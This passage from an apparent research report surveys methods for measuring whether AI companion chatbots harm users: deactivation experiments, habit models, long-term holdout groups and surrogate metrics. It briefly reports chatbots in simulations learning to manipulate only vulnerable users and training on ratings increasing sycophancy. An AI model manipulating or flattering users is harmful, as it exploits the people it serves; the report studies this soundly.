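In the Character.AI study, people who had used the app more intensively at the start were less likely to return for the second survey. Each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning. The second survey therefore under-represents intensive users, who are of most interest. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of who returned, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from characteristics they did not measure. Much of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific.

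### What required use and payment change

A fixed schedule makes the arms easier to compare, because everyone gets a similar amount of conversation and any difference must come from what the chatbot wrote. But it also removes one of the main ways a chatbot could harm people. A trial that prescribes ten minutes a day won't detect harm that an unrestricted chatbot might cause by drawing people into three hours of conversation a night.

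Requiring participants to use a chatbot also keeps them talking to ones they would otherwise have abandoned. Kirk's participants came to like the cold versions more over the month, but outside the trial many might have left after the first dull conversation. The trial therefore shows that people can get used to a more reserved chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to keep using one.

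Payment adds to this problem. Kirk's participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and Ibrahim's earned about $12 an hour plus $10 for completing all 12 conversations. The low dropout rates in these trials are therefore weak evidence of how much people wanted to use the chatbots. Payment may also explain some of the sadness in the final week of Kirk's trial, because participants were losing a pleasant source of income as well as the chatbot. It can't easily explain the difference between warm and cold versions, because both groups received the same pay.

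Researchers could reduce these problems by dividing a trial into two stages. In the first month, participants would have short scheduled conversations, so that researchers could compare the chatbots' effects at equal exposure. For the next five months, participants could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked and would earn money only for answering surveys. They would then have no financial reason to keep using it, and those who stopped would still be paid to complete the last survey. The researchers would include everyone when comparing the arms and treat hours of use as an outcome.

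### Behaviour is not the same as a training rule

None of these trials compared systems that a developer had trained under different rules about user signals. Fang's team varied the voice and the topic, Kirk's team steered a model that was already trained, Ibrahim's team changed a model's instructions, and Stray's team rearranged posts. A restriction works only if it changes how a system behaves and that change helps people. These trials test only whether changes in behaviour help people.

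Filling the gap with results from other experiments could give badly wrong answers. For example, one could take the increase in sycophancy that the PRISM-X experiment measured from training on ratings, and multiply it by the harm per unit of sycophancy in Ibrahim's trial. But harm may not rise steadily with the behaviour being restricted. In Kirk's trial, users were more attached to a chatbot with a warmth of +0.5 than to one with a warmth of +1. A restriction that reduced warmth from +1 to +0.5 would look successful in a test of the model's behaviour, but could make users more attached.

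Training also changes several kinds of behaviour at once, and steering can too. Kirk's team found that their warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so warmth alone may not explain their results. The chatbots in Williams and Carroll's simulations learned to manipulate only vulnerable users. A steering vector or a fixed instruction changes a chatbot's behaviour in the same way in every conversation, so making a chatbot slightly warmer for 2,000 people can't reproduce that kind of harm.

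The missing trial of a restriction could use existing methods. Han and colleagues have already given real users chatbots trained with different weights on hearts. Researchers could give models trained that way to recruited participants and survey the participants as Kirk's team did. Academics could do this on a small scale with an openly available model and volunteers' ratings, but only a company has the millions of ratings that its commercial chatbots learn from.

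## Withdrawal experiments

In a withdrawal experiment, researchers randomly choose some users to stop using a chatbot for a set time and compare them with users who carry on. Even in a well-designed trial of a restricted chatbot, researchers mostly observe people while they still have it, and records of use can't show how they would cope without it. For example, someone who runs every text to her friends through a chatbot is active every day, whether losing it would distress her or barely bother her.

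If a participant craves the chatbot after losing access, her urge to use it will probably rise in the first few days. If she switches to a rival, she wanted a chatbot but not this one in particular. If she is writing to friends without anxiety by the second week, the chatbot was probably sustaining that anxiety. If she uses the chatbot less once she has it back, some of her earlier use was habit.

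Withdrawal also suits a product that most people already use. Dora Zhao, who led the experiment described next, said earlier trials had mostly studied people starting to use AI (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*). Her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 to give up all AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it mainly for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

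The control group's one-day break made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. The team relied on participants' own reports for other assistants used on a phone. Among people who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their break.

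| Outcome | Fourteen-day group compared with one-day group (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness over the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

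The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant, but it grew over the fortnight (p < 0.001). Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably. In written answers, 7.7% of the fourteen-day group described asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants displace such small exchanges even when people don't use them for company.

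The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The p-values imply 95% intervals of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the fall in loneliness during the break and 0.03 to 0.30 SD for the fall two weeks later. The true effect could be tiny, and its apparent growth after the break could be due to chance. The team chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 SD. If the true effect is much smaller, estimates that reach significance tend to be inflated by chance. The main analysis also departed from the registered plan, although the planned type of analysis gave similar estimates.

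Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey at the end of the break, but only 74% of the one-day control group did, perhaps because the fourteen-day group could earn $80 for keeping to its break and the control group only $5.71. If contented people were more likely to leave the control group, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group. The researchers adjusted for missing answers, but some bias may remain.

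Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a fortnight, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Usage records didn't confirm another of their self-reports. Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group (a difference of 0.43 SD), but the records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in time on ChatGPT (p = 0.80). The records covered fewer people and only one product, so they don't rule out a real reduction. But people who have just been paid to abstain may also underestimate how much they have resumed using AI. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that use stayed lower.

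The sample probably excluded the most dependent users, because everyone had to be willing to stop for $40 a week. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

Whether a restriction on user-facing optimisation would reduce loneliness depends mainly on why loneliness fell in the experiment. If people had stopped asking their relatives for recipes because ChatGPT was useful, a version never trained on thumbs-ups would have the same effect. The experiment compared using AI with not using it, so it can't show how much of the loneliness a different training rule would prevent.

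### Measuring habit with a temporary payment

Researchers can also pay people to use a product less and then see what they do when the payments stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) applies this method to social media and builds an economic model around it. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit, in which past use raises present demand, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

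The model treats habit as a stock that use builds up and time wears down:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

where

- t is a period of three weeks;
- xₜ is how much a person uses the apps in that period;
- sₜ is the habit stock left over from earlier periods;
- ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over into the next period.

A larger stock makes people want to use the apps more. The model represents self-control problems separately, as a temptation γ (gamma). When planning ahead, people judge use by its real value to them, but in the moment they act as if each hour were worth γ more.

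About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use over several months in 2020. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Separately, a random 60% received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Nobody paid them to use it, and changes to a limit took effect only the next day.

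The bonus for staying away reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the bonus did more than restrain people temporarily.

From these three figures, Allcott and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the stock carries over and that each minute of stock raises daily use by about 1.15 minutes. Cutting use by 56 minutes therefore lowers the next period's stock by about 17 minutes, which lowers use by about 19 minutes. In the period after that, stock is 0.30 × (17 + 19) ≈ 11 minutes lower and use is about 12 minutes lower. The researchers chose the two parameters to fit these results, so the match with the data doesn't test the model.

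Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of people with the tool still had limits that would have reduced their original use. People content with their app use would have had little reason to keep such limits. The team estimated temptation at $1.09 an hour, meaning that a charge of that size would reduce use to the level people would choose in advance.

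Habit amplifies the effect of temptation, because giving in today raises demand tomorrow. In the model, removing temptation would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, about twice the immediate reduction. This estimate is less certain than the measured effects, because the model predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as the habit fades, but in the experiment it shrank slightly.

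Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that habit isn't necessarily harmful, since it can reflect learning or other investments that make a product more valuable. For example, someone who has learned to get good answers from a chatbot will want to use it more. The limits provide better evidence of harm because they show people trying to use the apps less. Substitution complicates both measures. People spent roughly half the time that the limits removed on other phone apps, while the bonus caused no detectable shift to other phone apps.

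*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They socialised more with family and friends, but watched more television alone. They reported higher well-being and became less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower monetary value on it. The price someone demands before giving up a product for a while may therefore overstate how much they will miss it, which matters for any trial that uses that price to measure dependence.

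### When a company changes or removes a companion

Companies sometimes carry out their own withdrawals, without random assignment. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a platform changed, restricted or shut down an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, it compared posts in the product's Reddit communities from the 90 days before the change with those from about two weeks after it. It also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends.

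In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%, though the rise in stress gradually faded. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 25%.

These figures describe posts rather than diagnoses, and the people who post after an upsetting change may differ from those who posted before it. The researchers also included only cases in which users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction. The results therefore can't show how users react to updates in general.

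Julian De Freitas has studied two of the best-known cases, Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in 2025. Boles reports that the share of posts that were negative rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, notes that the Replika increase lasted almost a month. Users said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

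This grief doesn't prove harmful dependence. Replika users surveyed for *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology. But they expected to mourn a pet even more, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and few people would call love for a pet a harmful dependence. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can bring real benefits, though it leaves users vulnerable to the company's decisions.

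How strongly users react also depends on how the company handles the change. Do and colleagues found that the odds of posts expressing loneliness rose 49% more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model. The range is wide, from 7% to 108%, and the cases differed in other ways. Still, if the same bond can cause more or less distress depending on how it ends, distress is a poor measure of whether the bond was harmful.

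Losing a good friend and giving up a harmful habit can both cause distress at first, so how people fare later is more informative. Someone who loses a good friend may remain worse off, while someone who escapes a harmful habit should eventually do better than similar people who kept it. Telling these apart requires randomly assigning some users to continue as before, which a company's sudden update doesn't do.

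Half of the 30 cases arose from safety concerns or from legal or other outside rules. Limits on optimising for approval and engagement could cause similar upset if a company imposed them on existing users, especially if they made a familiar chatbot colder. GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, so the complaints about it don't show that the change was bad for users. A trial that moves people to a restricted chatbot should allow time for the upset to pass before measuring the main outcome.

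### Adding a pause to a trial of a restriction

Researchers can test whether a restriction makes a chatbot easier to give up by randomising users twice. They first randomly assign new users to the restricted or the unrestricted version for six months. Then they randomly choose half of each group to stop using all chatbots for two weeks, while the other half continue as usual.

The pause puts the two arms in the same situation. Nobody who keeps to it is talking to a chatbot, so any difference between the paused groups must come from the previous six months. The researchers calculate the effect of the pause in each arm and subtract one from the other:

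Δ = [Y(U, pause) − Y(U, carry on)] − [Y(R, pause) − Y(R, carry on)]

U is the unrestricted version, R is the restricted one, and each Y is the average outcome in one of the four groups. Δ (delta) is the difference of differences. In this invented example, each group has 2,000 people, and both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Invented result | U, carry on | U, pause | R, carry on | R, pause | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
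| Urge to use a chatbot, day 3 | 30 | 45 | 28 | 37 | +6 |
| Loneliness, day 14 | 42 | 39 | 39 | 38 | −2 |
| Minutes of chatbot use a day, four weeks after the pause | 40 | 30 | 36 | 33 | −7 |

The pause raised the urge to use a chatbot by 15 points in the unrestricted arm and 9 in the restricted arm. Training on user signals therefore made stopping harder by 6 points on this measure.

Pausing chatbot use reduced loneliness by 3 points in the unrestricted arm and by 1 in the restricted arm, so Δ is (−3) − (−1) = −2. Unrestricted users were 3 points lonelier than restricted users among people who kept using the chatbot, and 1 point lonelier among those who paused. Two of the 3 points of harm from the unrestricted training therefore disappeared within two weeks, and 1 point remained. The 1-point fall in the restricted arm is an effect of chatbot use that the restriction did not prevent, which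 could include the kind of displacement that Zhao and colleagues describe.

The last row suggests that more of the use was habit in the unrestricted arm than in the restricted one. Heavier users can cut more minutes, so researchers should compare percentages as well. Use fell by 25% in the unrestricted arm and by about 8% in the restricted one, so heavier use alone doesn't explain the difference.

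Δ is less precise than an ordinary comparison of two arms because it combines the chance errors of four groups. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for a Δ of −2 runs from about −3.8 to −0.2. A two-arm comparison with the same 8,000 people would give an interval half as wide.

People who break the pause can distort the result. Suppose two weeks without a chatbot would lower loneliness by 4 points in both arms, but 90% of restricted users keep to the pause and only 60% of unrestricted users do. If those who break it get no benefit, average loneliness would fall by 3.6 points in the restricted arm and 2.4 points in the unrestricted arm. The restricted chatbot would then appear to cause more loneliness, only because its users found it easier to stop. Researchers should therefore report the share of people in each arm who broke the pause as an outcome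 in its own right.

Researchers should also choose the people who will pause from everyone originally assigned, including those who have already stopped using the chatbot. Participants should agree to a possible pause before the trial begins but not learn its date, so that they don't use the chatbot less or collect answers in advance. Paying participants the same bonus for following their instructions, whether to pause or to carry on, would remove one likely cause of the uneven dropout in Zhao's experiment.

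## Long-term holdout groups

A two-week pause shows how people cope without a chatbot they already use, but not how another year of use would affect them. Companies usually test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to keep it. A long-term holdout is a random group of users whom a company keeps on an older or different version of its product for months or years while everyone else receives its changes. The company doesn't need to recruit or pay anyone, and it can observe people using the product as they please.

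### Choosing the group and keeping it intact

The company should draw accounts at random from its whole list of users. If it draws only from people who log in that week, it will pick too many heavy users, a problem that Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias. In *Better Feeds* (2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues advise companies to make the holdout group resemble the user base in age, region and level of use. They also recommend including extra people from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users.

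If a holdout has a larger share of heavy users than the whole user base, analysts have to weight the results when they calculate averages. For example, if the heaviest 1% of users make up 10% of the holdout, each of them gets a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 and everyone else gets 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The company should identify heavy users by how much they used the product before the holdout began, because the version they receive may change their use afterwards. It should also randomise new accounts when they are opened, because it can measure what a restriction prevents only in new users.

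Each person has to stay in the same group throughout. Many websites recognise visitors by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. A visitor who deletes it looks like a new person and may end up in the other group. If 5% of visitors deleted their cookies each month, the company could still identify only 54% of the original group after a year. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses this problem along with survivorship bias, which arises when analysts compare only the people still using the product at the end.

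A chatbot company can avoid most of the cookie problem by assigning accounts, rather than browsers, to a version, although someone with separate work and private accounts may still use both. To avoid survivorship bias, it should count everyone it originally assigned and record zero use for those who left.

The company should also set its measurement dates in advance, for example one, six and twelve months after assignment, and survey both groups in the same week. Analysts who check the results every day and stop when a difference looks significant will often report a difference that arose by chance.

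### Withholding one change or all of them

A single-change holdout withholds one feature or rule from some users but gives them every other update. An all-change holdout withholds everything the company releases during the holdout period. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how online platforms set goals for their teams, typically over 6 to 12 months, and measure progress against a group that did not receive the new features. *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, a blog post from Statsig, which sells software for running experiments, describes teams that hold out 1% to 5% of users for half a year, then release them and hold out a new group.

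An all-change holdout measures the combined effect of many small changes, which Meta's weekly tests of its AI characters could not do. But it doesn't show which change caused the effect. If people using the current chatbot are lonelier than people who kept last year's version, the cause could be training on ratings, a new voice or better memory.

Testing a restriction therefore requires a holdout in which the two groups' chatbots differ only in a training rule. The company would update both chatbots on the same dates with the same features, but would train only one of them on user signals throughout the test. It would also have to keep the two groups' conversations separate in training to prevent interference.

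Companies have kept holdout groups for years. Twitter began holding some users on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Facebook kept a group of users without advertisements. Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* how researchers "stumbled upon" this group and used it to study how ads affect users' welfare. Researchers studying harm can therefore later use holdouts that companies created for their own purposes.

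### Giving both groups the same version at the end

Two groups in a holdout can behave differently because they are using different products today, or because months of use have taught them different habits. Researchers at Google separated these effects while studying ad blindness, in which people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe an experiment in three stages:

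1. In the pre-period, both groups see the same ads, so that the researchers can check that the groups behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, which usually lasts about three months, one group sees a different number or selection of ads.
3. In the post-period, both groups see the same ads again. If one group still clicks less often, the reason must be what its members experienced during the treatment period.

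The team found it "basically impossible" to isolate the learned effect by statistically modelling the treatment period alone. The immediate effect of showing different ads was often much larger than the learned effect, and it changed with the seasons and other updates to the system.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended, so Google added a comparison that worked during the treatment. Each day, a computer picked a new set of people from a large pool who normally saw the ordinary ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. They saw the same ads as the long-term treatment group, so any difference in clicking had to come from that group's longer exposure to the new ads. Repeating this daily let the researchers track how people's clicking habits developed. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click shifted and then gradually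 levelled off.

Google found strong learned effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business, although a short test might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

To test a restriction, one group could use the restricted chatbot for a year while another used the unrestricted one. In the post-period, both groups would use the same version for a month. If people from the unrestricted group still stayed up later talking to it than the other group did, they would probably have carried over a habit. A pause can't show this, because nobody uses a chatbot during a pause.

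Chatbot users are more likely to notice the switch than people looking at search ads. If the company gave everyone the restricted version, only the unrestricted group would see the chatbot's personality change, and that alone might upset them. Switching both groups to a version that is new to them, such as the frozen model, would make the comparison fairer. Many chatbots also store notes about their users, which could keep the old pattern of conversation going. Switching off memory for a random half of each group would help separate the effect of the notes from that of people's own habits.

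### When the long run contradicted the short run

Immediate and learned effects can point in opposite directions, which is one way a change can look good after a month and bad after a year. Hohnhold and colleagues found that learning roughly followed an exponential curve. A simple model of the total effect on use is then

Effect(t) = D + L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

where

- t is the time since the change;
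- D is the immediate effect;
- L is the learned effect once it has fully developed;
- h is the half-life, the time the learned effect takes to reach half its full size.

Suppose a chatbot starts ending its replies with teasing questions. People immediately send 1% more messages, but they gradually tire of the trick, and this fatigue would eventually reduce messages by 1.5%. Half of the remaining reduction takes effect every three months.

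| Invented example: change in messages sent | Immediate effect | Learned effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | +1.00% | −0.08% | +0.92% |
| After 3 months | +1.00% | −0.75% | +0.25% |
| After 12 months | +1.00% | −1.41% | −0.41% |

The total effect turns negative after nearly five months. If the company gave some people in each group the same version after three months, the difference between them would show only the learned effect of −0.75%. The company could then see the reversal coming while the ordinary comparison still looked favourable.

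Cunningham and colleagues and Sigerson and colleagues report several real cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality scores for a random group of users | After a month, activity was higher on most measures, and views of posts were up by about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the holdout group's |
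| Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They gradually lost confidence and came back less often |

Facebook had used quality scores to help demote clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. Removing those two protections from a group known as the minimal integrity holdout had the largest effect.

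The evidence for these reversals is thin. The two-year Facebook result comes from a journalist's book, and neither paper gives its size. The YouTube figures come from a quotation in another book, and the notification result comes from Meta's own blog. Neither paper gives a margin of error for any of the four results, so outsiders can't judge how much chance contributed.

Still, the YouTube and notification cases are encouraging for anyone proposing a restriction. Both companies accepted a small early drop in use, which a restriction would probably also cause, and use later recovered. A company that judged the same changes after two weeks might have abandoned them.

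### How often does the direction change?

Most of the 26 experts at the workshop Sigerson and colleagues organised thought such reversals were rare. They agreed that the published literature probably overstates how common reversals are, because surprising results are more interesting to write about. They expected reversals mainly in a few areas, including changes to content quality, pricing, and games that pressure players to spend money and then lose them.

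The workshop report cites evidence from several companies. Netflix looked back at 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision to launch would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Google found that short-run effects are usually in the same direction as long-run ones.

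This is better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, but two months is too short to detect a reversal that takes two years. Microsoft's test for reversals was also strict, so it would not have counted a significant gain that turned into a small, uncertain loss.

Companies also tend to stop experiments early if the first results are clearly bad, so they have much less long-run evidence about changes that started badly than about changes that started well. Restrictions that reduce engagement in their first week are among the changes with less evidence. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge both this imbalance and the shortage of systematic public data on how effects develop.

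Effects often change in size even when they keep the same direction. At Pinterest, notification badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could more than double between two months and one year. The experts agreed that novelty often distorts the first few days of a test, but disagreed about how often the distortion would change a decision.

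They also noted that on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect starts at zero and follows the exponential curve, only about 15% of it has appeared after one week, about 28% after two weeks and 98% after six months. A short test might get the direction right but miss most of the effect.

### Dependence without a reversal

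The experts were mainly discussing business outcomes. Their standard problem is predicting how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily active users six months later. They suggest that chatbots may have a similar problem, but their evidence comes from products such as search engines, social media and streaming services. The report also leaves out methods for measuring the combined effect of many changes, so the consensus doesn't cover a company that makes its chatbot slightly more habit-forming with each release.

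If a company measures success by daily users, a person who has become dependent on its chatbot counts as a success. Suppose the learned effect in the invented example were +1.5% instead of −1.5%, because people had become unable to leave the chatbot alone. Use would be up by about 1.1% after a week and 2.4% after a year, which the company would see as a growing success. The figures would look the same if people had learned to get more out of the chatbot.

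A holdout that records only use can't distinguish a satisfied customer from someone who has repeatedly tried to cut down and failed. Jonathan Stray, an AI researcher at Berkeley interviewed for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), argues that retention is a partial sign of value because people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is reasonable for most users. But Cunningham and colleagues, who include Stray, define retention as a measure of people's "active choice" to use a platform, and someone who keeps trying and failing to cut down isn't making much of a choice.

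Some companies survey people in their holdouts. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a ranking system meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions" with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If half were in each group, the 95% interval would extend only about 0.012 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so any average effect would probably be very small, though a few people could still have been seriously harmed. Both groups were using Facebook, so the result doesn't show whether Facebook itself affects well-being.

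A holdout is more likely to detect a difference when the questions are specific. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. But Instagram found in a 2020 holdout that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop also said that "a narrow scope works" in its experience.

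For a chatbot, questions about lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down are therefore more promising than a question about life satisfaction. The company could also ask a random part of each group to pause their use after a year, to see whether the restriction made stopping easier. People would have to agree to the pause, so the company would need to invite both groups the same way and check whether similar people accepted in each.

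### A proposal to make holdouts compulsory

Moehring and colleagues want policymakers to require online platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months, starting a new group each year. They wrote the proposal for recommender systems, but it could apply to chatbots with some changes. Platforms would have to report at least three kinds of outcome: how many people were still active at set dates, what people said in surveys or interviews about their experiences, and wider measures such as well-being or conflict.

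Platforms would publish the combined results without revealing individual users' data. An independent auditor would check each year how the platform chose the holdout group and which systems both groups used. This matters because a company could make its latest product look better by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining the models that estimate a post's relevance.

The proposal is meant to change what companies aim for. A team has less reason to chase clicks this quarter if it knows the public will see how its users feel after a year. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a benefit that may take two years to appear.

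As a test of a restriction on user-facing optimisation, the proposal has several weaknesses:

- The holdout withholds nearly all of a year's changes, so it can't isolate the effect of training on user signals. A regulator would have to require a separate group that differed only in that rule.
- Each new group starts from the current product. If a chatbot became habit-forming three years ago, both groups would already be using a habit-forming version, and the comparison would show only what the latest year added. Keeping some people in the older groups would help.
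- Platforms would choose their own measures of well-being. Moehring and colleagues want them to use measures that outside researchers have validated as far as possible, but a company could still choose one that was unlikely to reveal dependence.
- Platforms could give both groups any change that was designed specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm and did not increase engagement or revenue. This exception protects people in the holdout, for example by letting them receive better safeguards against suicidal thoughts. But if a company classed its limit on flattery as such a change, both groups would receive it and the holdout couldn't test it.

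The main practical objection to long-term holdouts is the burden they impose. Statsig points out that engineers have to maintain and test a separate code path for every feature they withhold. Sigerson and colleagues add that holdouts deny some people a better product, and say that companies usually reserve long ones for their most important changes. To test a restriction, the developer would also have to keep training and running a second line of models.

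Stray told Hendrix that companies also don't discuss such results with one another because they regard them as trade secrets, and that academics can't run the experiments themselves. Moehring and colleagues would let companies keep the details of their product changes private and publish only the overall effects. This would protect the companies' plans but make the results harder to interpret. In a test of a restriction, the company would at least have to publish the training rule that differed between the two groups.

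### Have AI developers published such a holdout?

No AI developer appears to have published a long-term holdout that measured users' well-being, although some may have run one privately. The closest work is OpenAI's research with MIT, which OpenAI describes as two parallel studies, one observing how people used ChatGPT and the other a controlled trial.

In the observational study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 users, ran automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months to see how their use changed. Tracking them could reveal a growing habit, but it can't show whether the way OpenAI trained the chatbot caused it, because no randomly chosen group used a different version. The four-week controlled trial by Fang and colleagues did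 not vary that training either.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before this research. It already had much of what a holdout requires, since it ran A/B tests on random groups of users and had surveyed thousands of people about their experiences. It would also have needed to keep a small share of users for a year on a model trained without user ratings, and to ask them and everyone else the same questions about dependence.

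## Surrogate metrics for delayed outcomes

A developer may replace a chatbot several times before a year-long holdout gives a result. Researchers who can't wait that long use a surrogate metric, a quantity they measure early to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, often track tumour size because few patients may die in the first months of a trial. A good surrogate for dependence would let a developer compare a restricted and an unrestricted chatbot within weeks, though a bad one could make the more harmful version look better.

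### From early measurements to a later outcome

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome, which they call a surrogate index. The method needs two sets of data. In the new experiment, researchers know which version each person received and have the early measurements, but the later outcome hasn't happened yet. In an older dataset, they have the early measurements and the outcome, but no record of who received which version. They then take three steps:

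1. They use the older data to fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early measurements.
2. They apply the model to everyone in the new experiment.
3. They subtract the average prediction in the control arm from the average in the treatment arm.

In symbols:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x] in the older data

τ = E[μ(S₁, X) − μ(S₀, X)] in the new experiment

where

- Y is the later outcome, such as satisfaction with life after a year;
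- S is the set of early measurements, such as sessions per week in the first month;
- S₁ and S₀ are the early measurements a person would have with the new version and with the comparison version;
- X is what researchers knew about the person before the experiment, such as age;
- μ (mu) is the surrogate index, and τ is the effect on the later outcome.

If the model is a straight line based on one early measurement, τ is the line's slope multiplied by the difference in that measurement between the arms.

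The result is the true long-term effect if the new experiment assigned people at random and two other assumptions hold:

Surrogacy: W ⫫ Y | S, X in the new experiment

Comparability: P ⫫ Y | S, X

Here W is the person's arm, P is the dataset the person belongs to, ⫫ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Surrogacy, a condition the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, requires that the version of a product someone uses affect the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. If two people have the same early measurements and background, knowing which version each one used must not help predict how they will be doing in a year. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies this condition to discounts on a digital subscription. Here it requires that a discount affect whether customers stay only through things the company can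 already observe, such as how much they read and spend in the first months.

Comparability requires the relationship between early measurements and the outcome to be the same in both datasets. If people with ten sessions a week averaged 65 for satisfaction in the old records, those with ten sessions a week in the new experiment must also average 65.

Researchers can't test these assumptions with the new experiment and the old records alone, because neither contains both the treatment arm and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore checked the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where earlier researchers had run a randomised trial with welfare recipients and followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that time by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set those long-term results aside and predicted them with a model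 fitted to data on people in three other places.

The index estimated an effect of 6.1 points from the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefit payments, and 1.1 points from the first quarter alone. Assuming that the average effect over the six quarters would continue would have given 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefit later faded. The team could tell that six quarters were enough, and one far too few, only by comparing the estimates with the nine-year results.

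### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a company has records of people who used its earlier chatbots for a year. Their life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 60 plus half a point for each weekly session, mostly because people who found the chatbots useful came back more often. The company then runs a one-month trial of a restricted and an unrestricted version. The unrestricted version raises use from 10 to 12 sessions a week by making some people uneasy when they are away from it.

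| Invented example | Restricted | Unrestricted | Difference |
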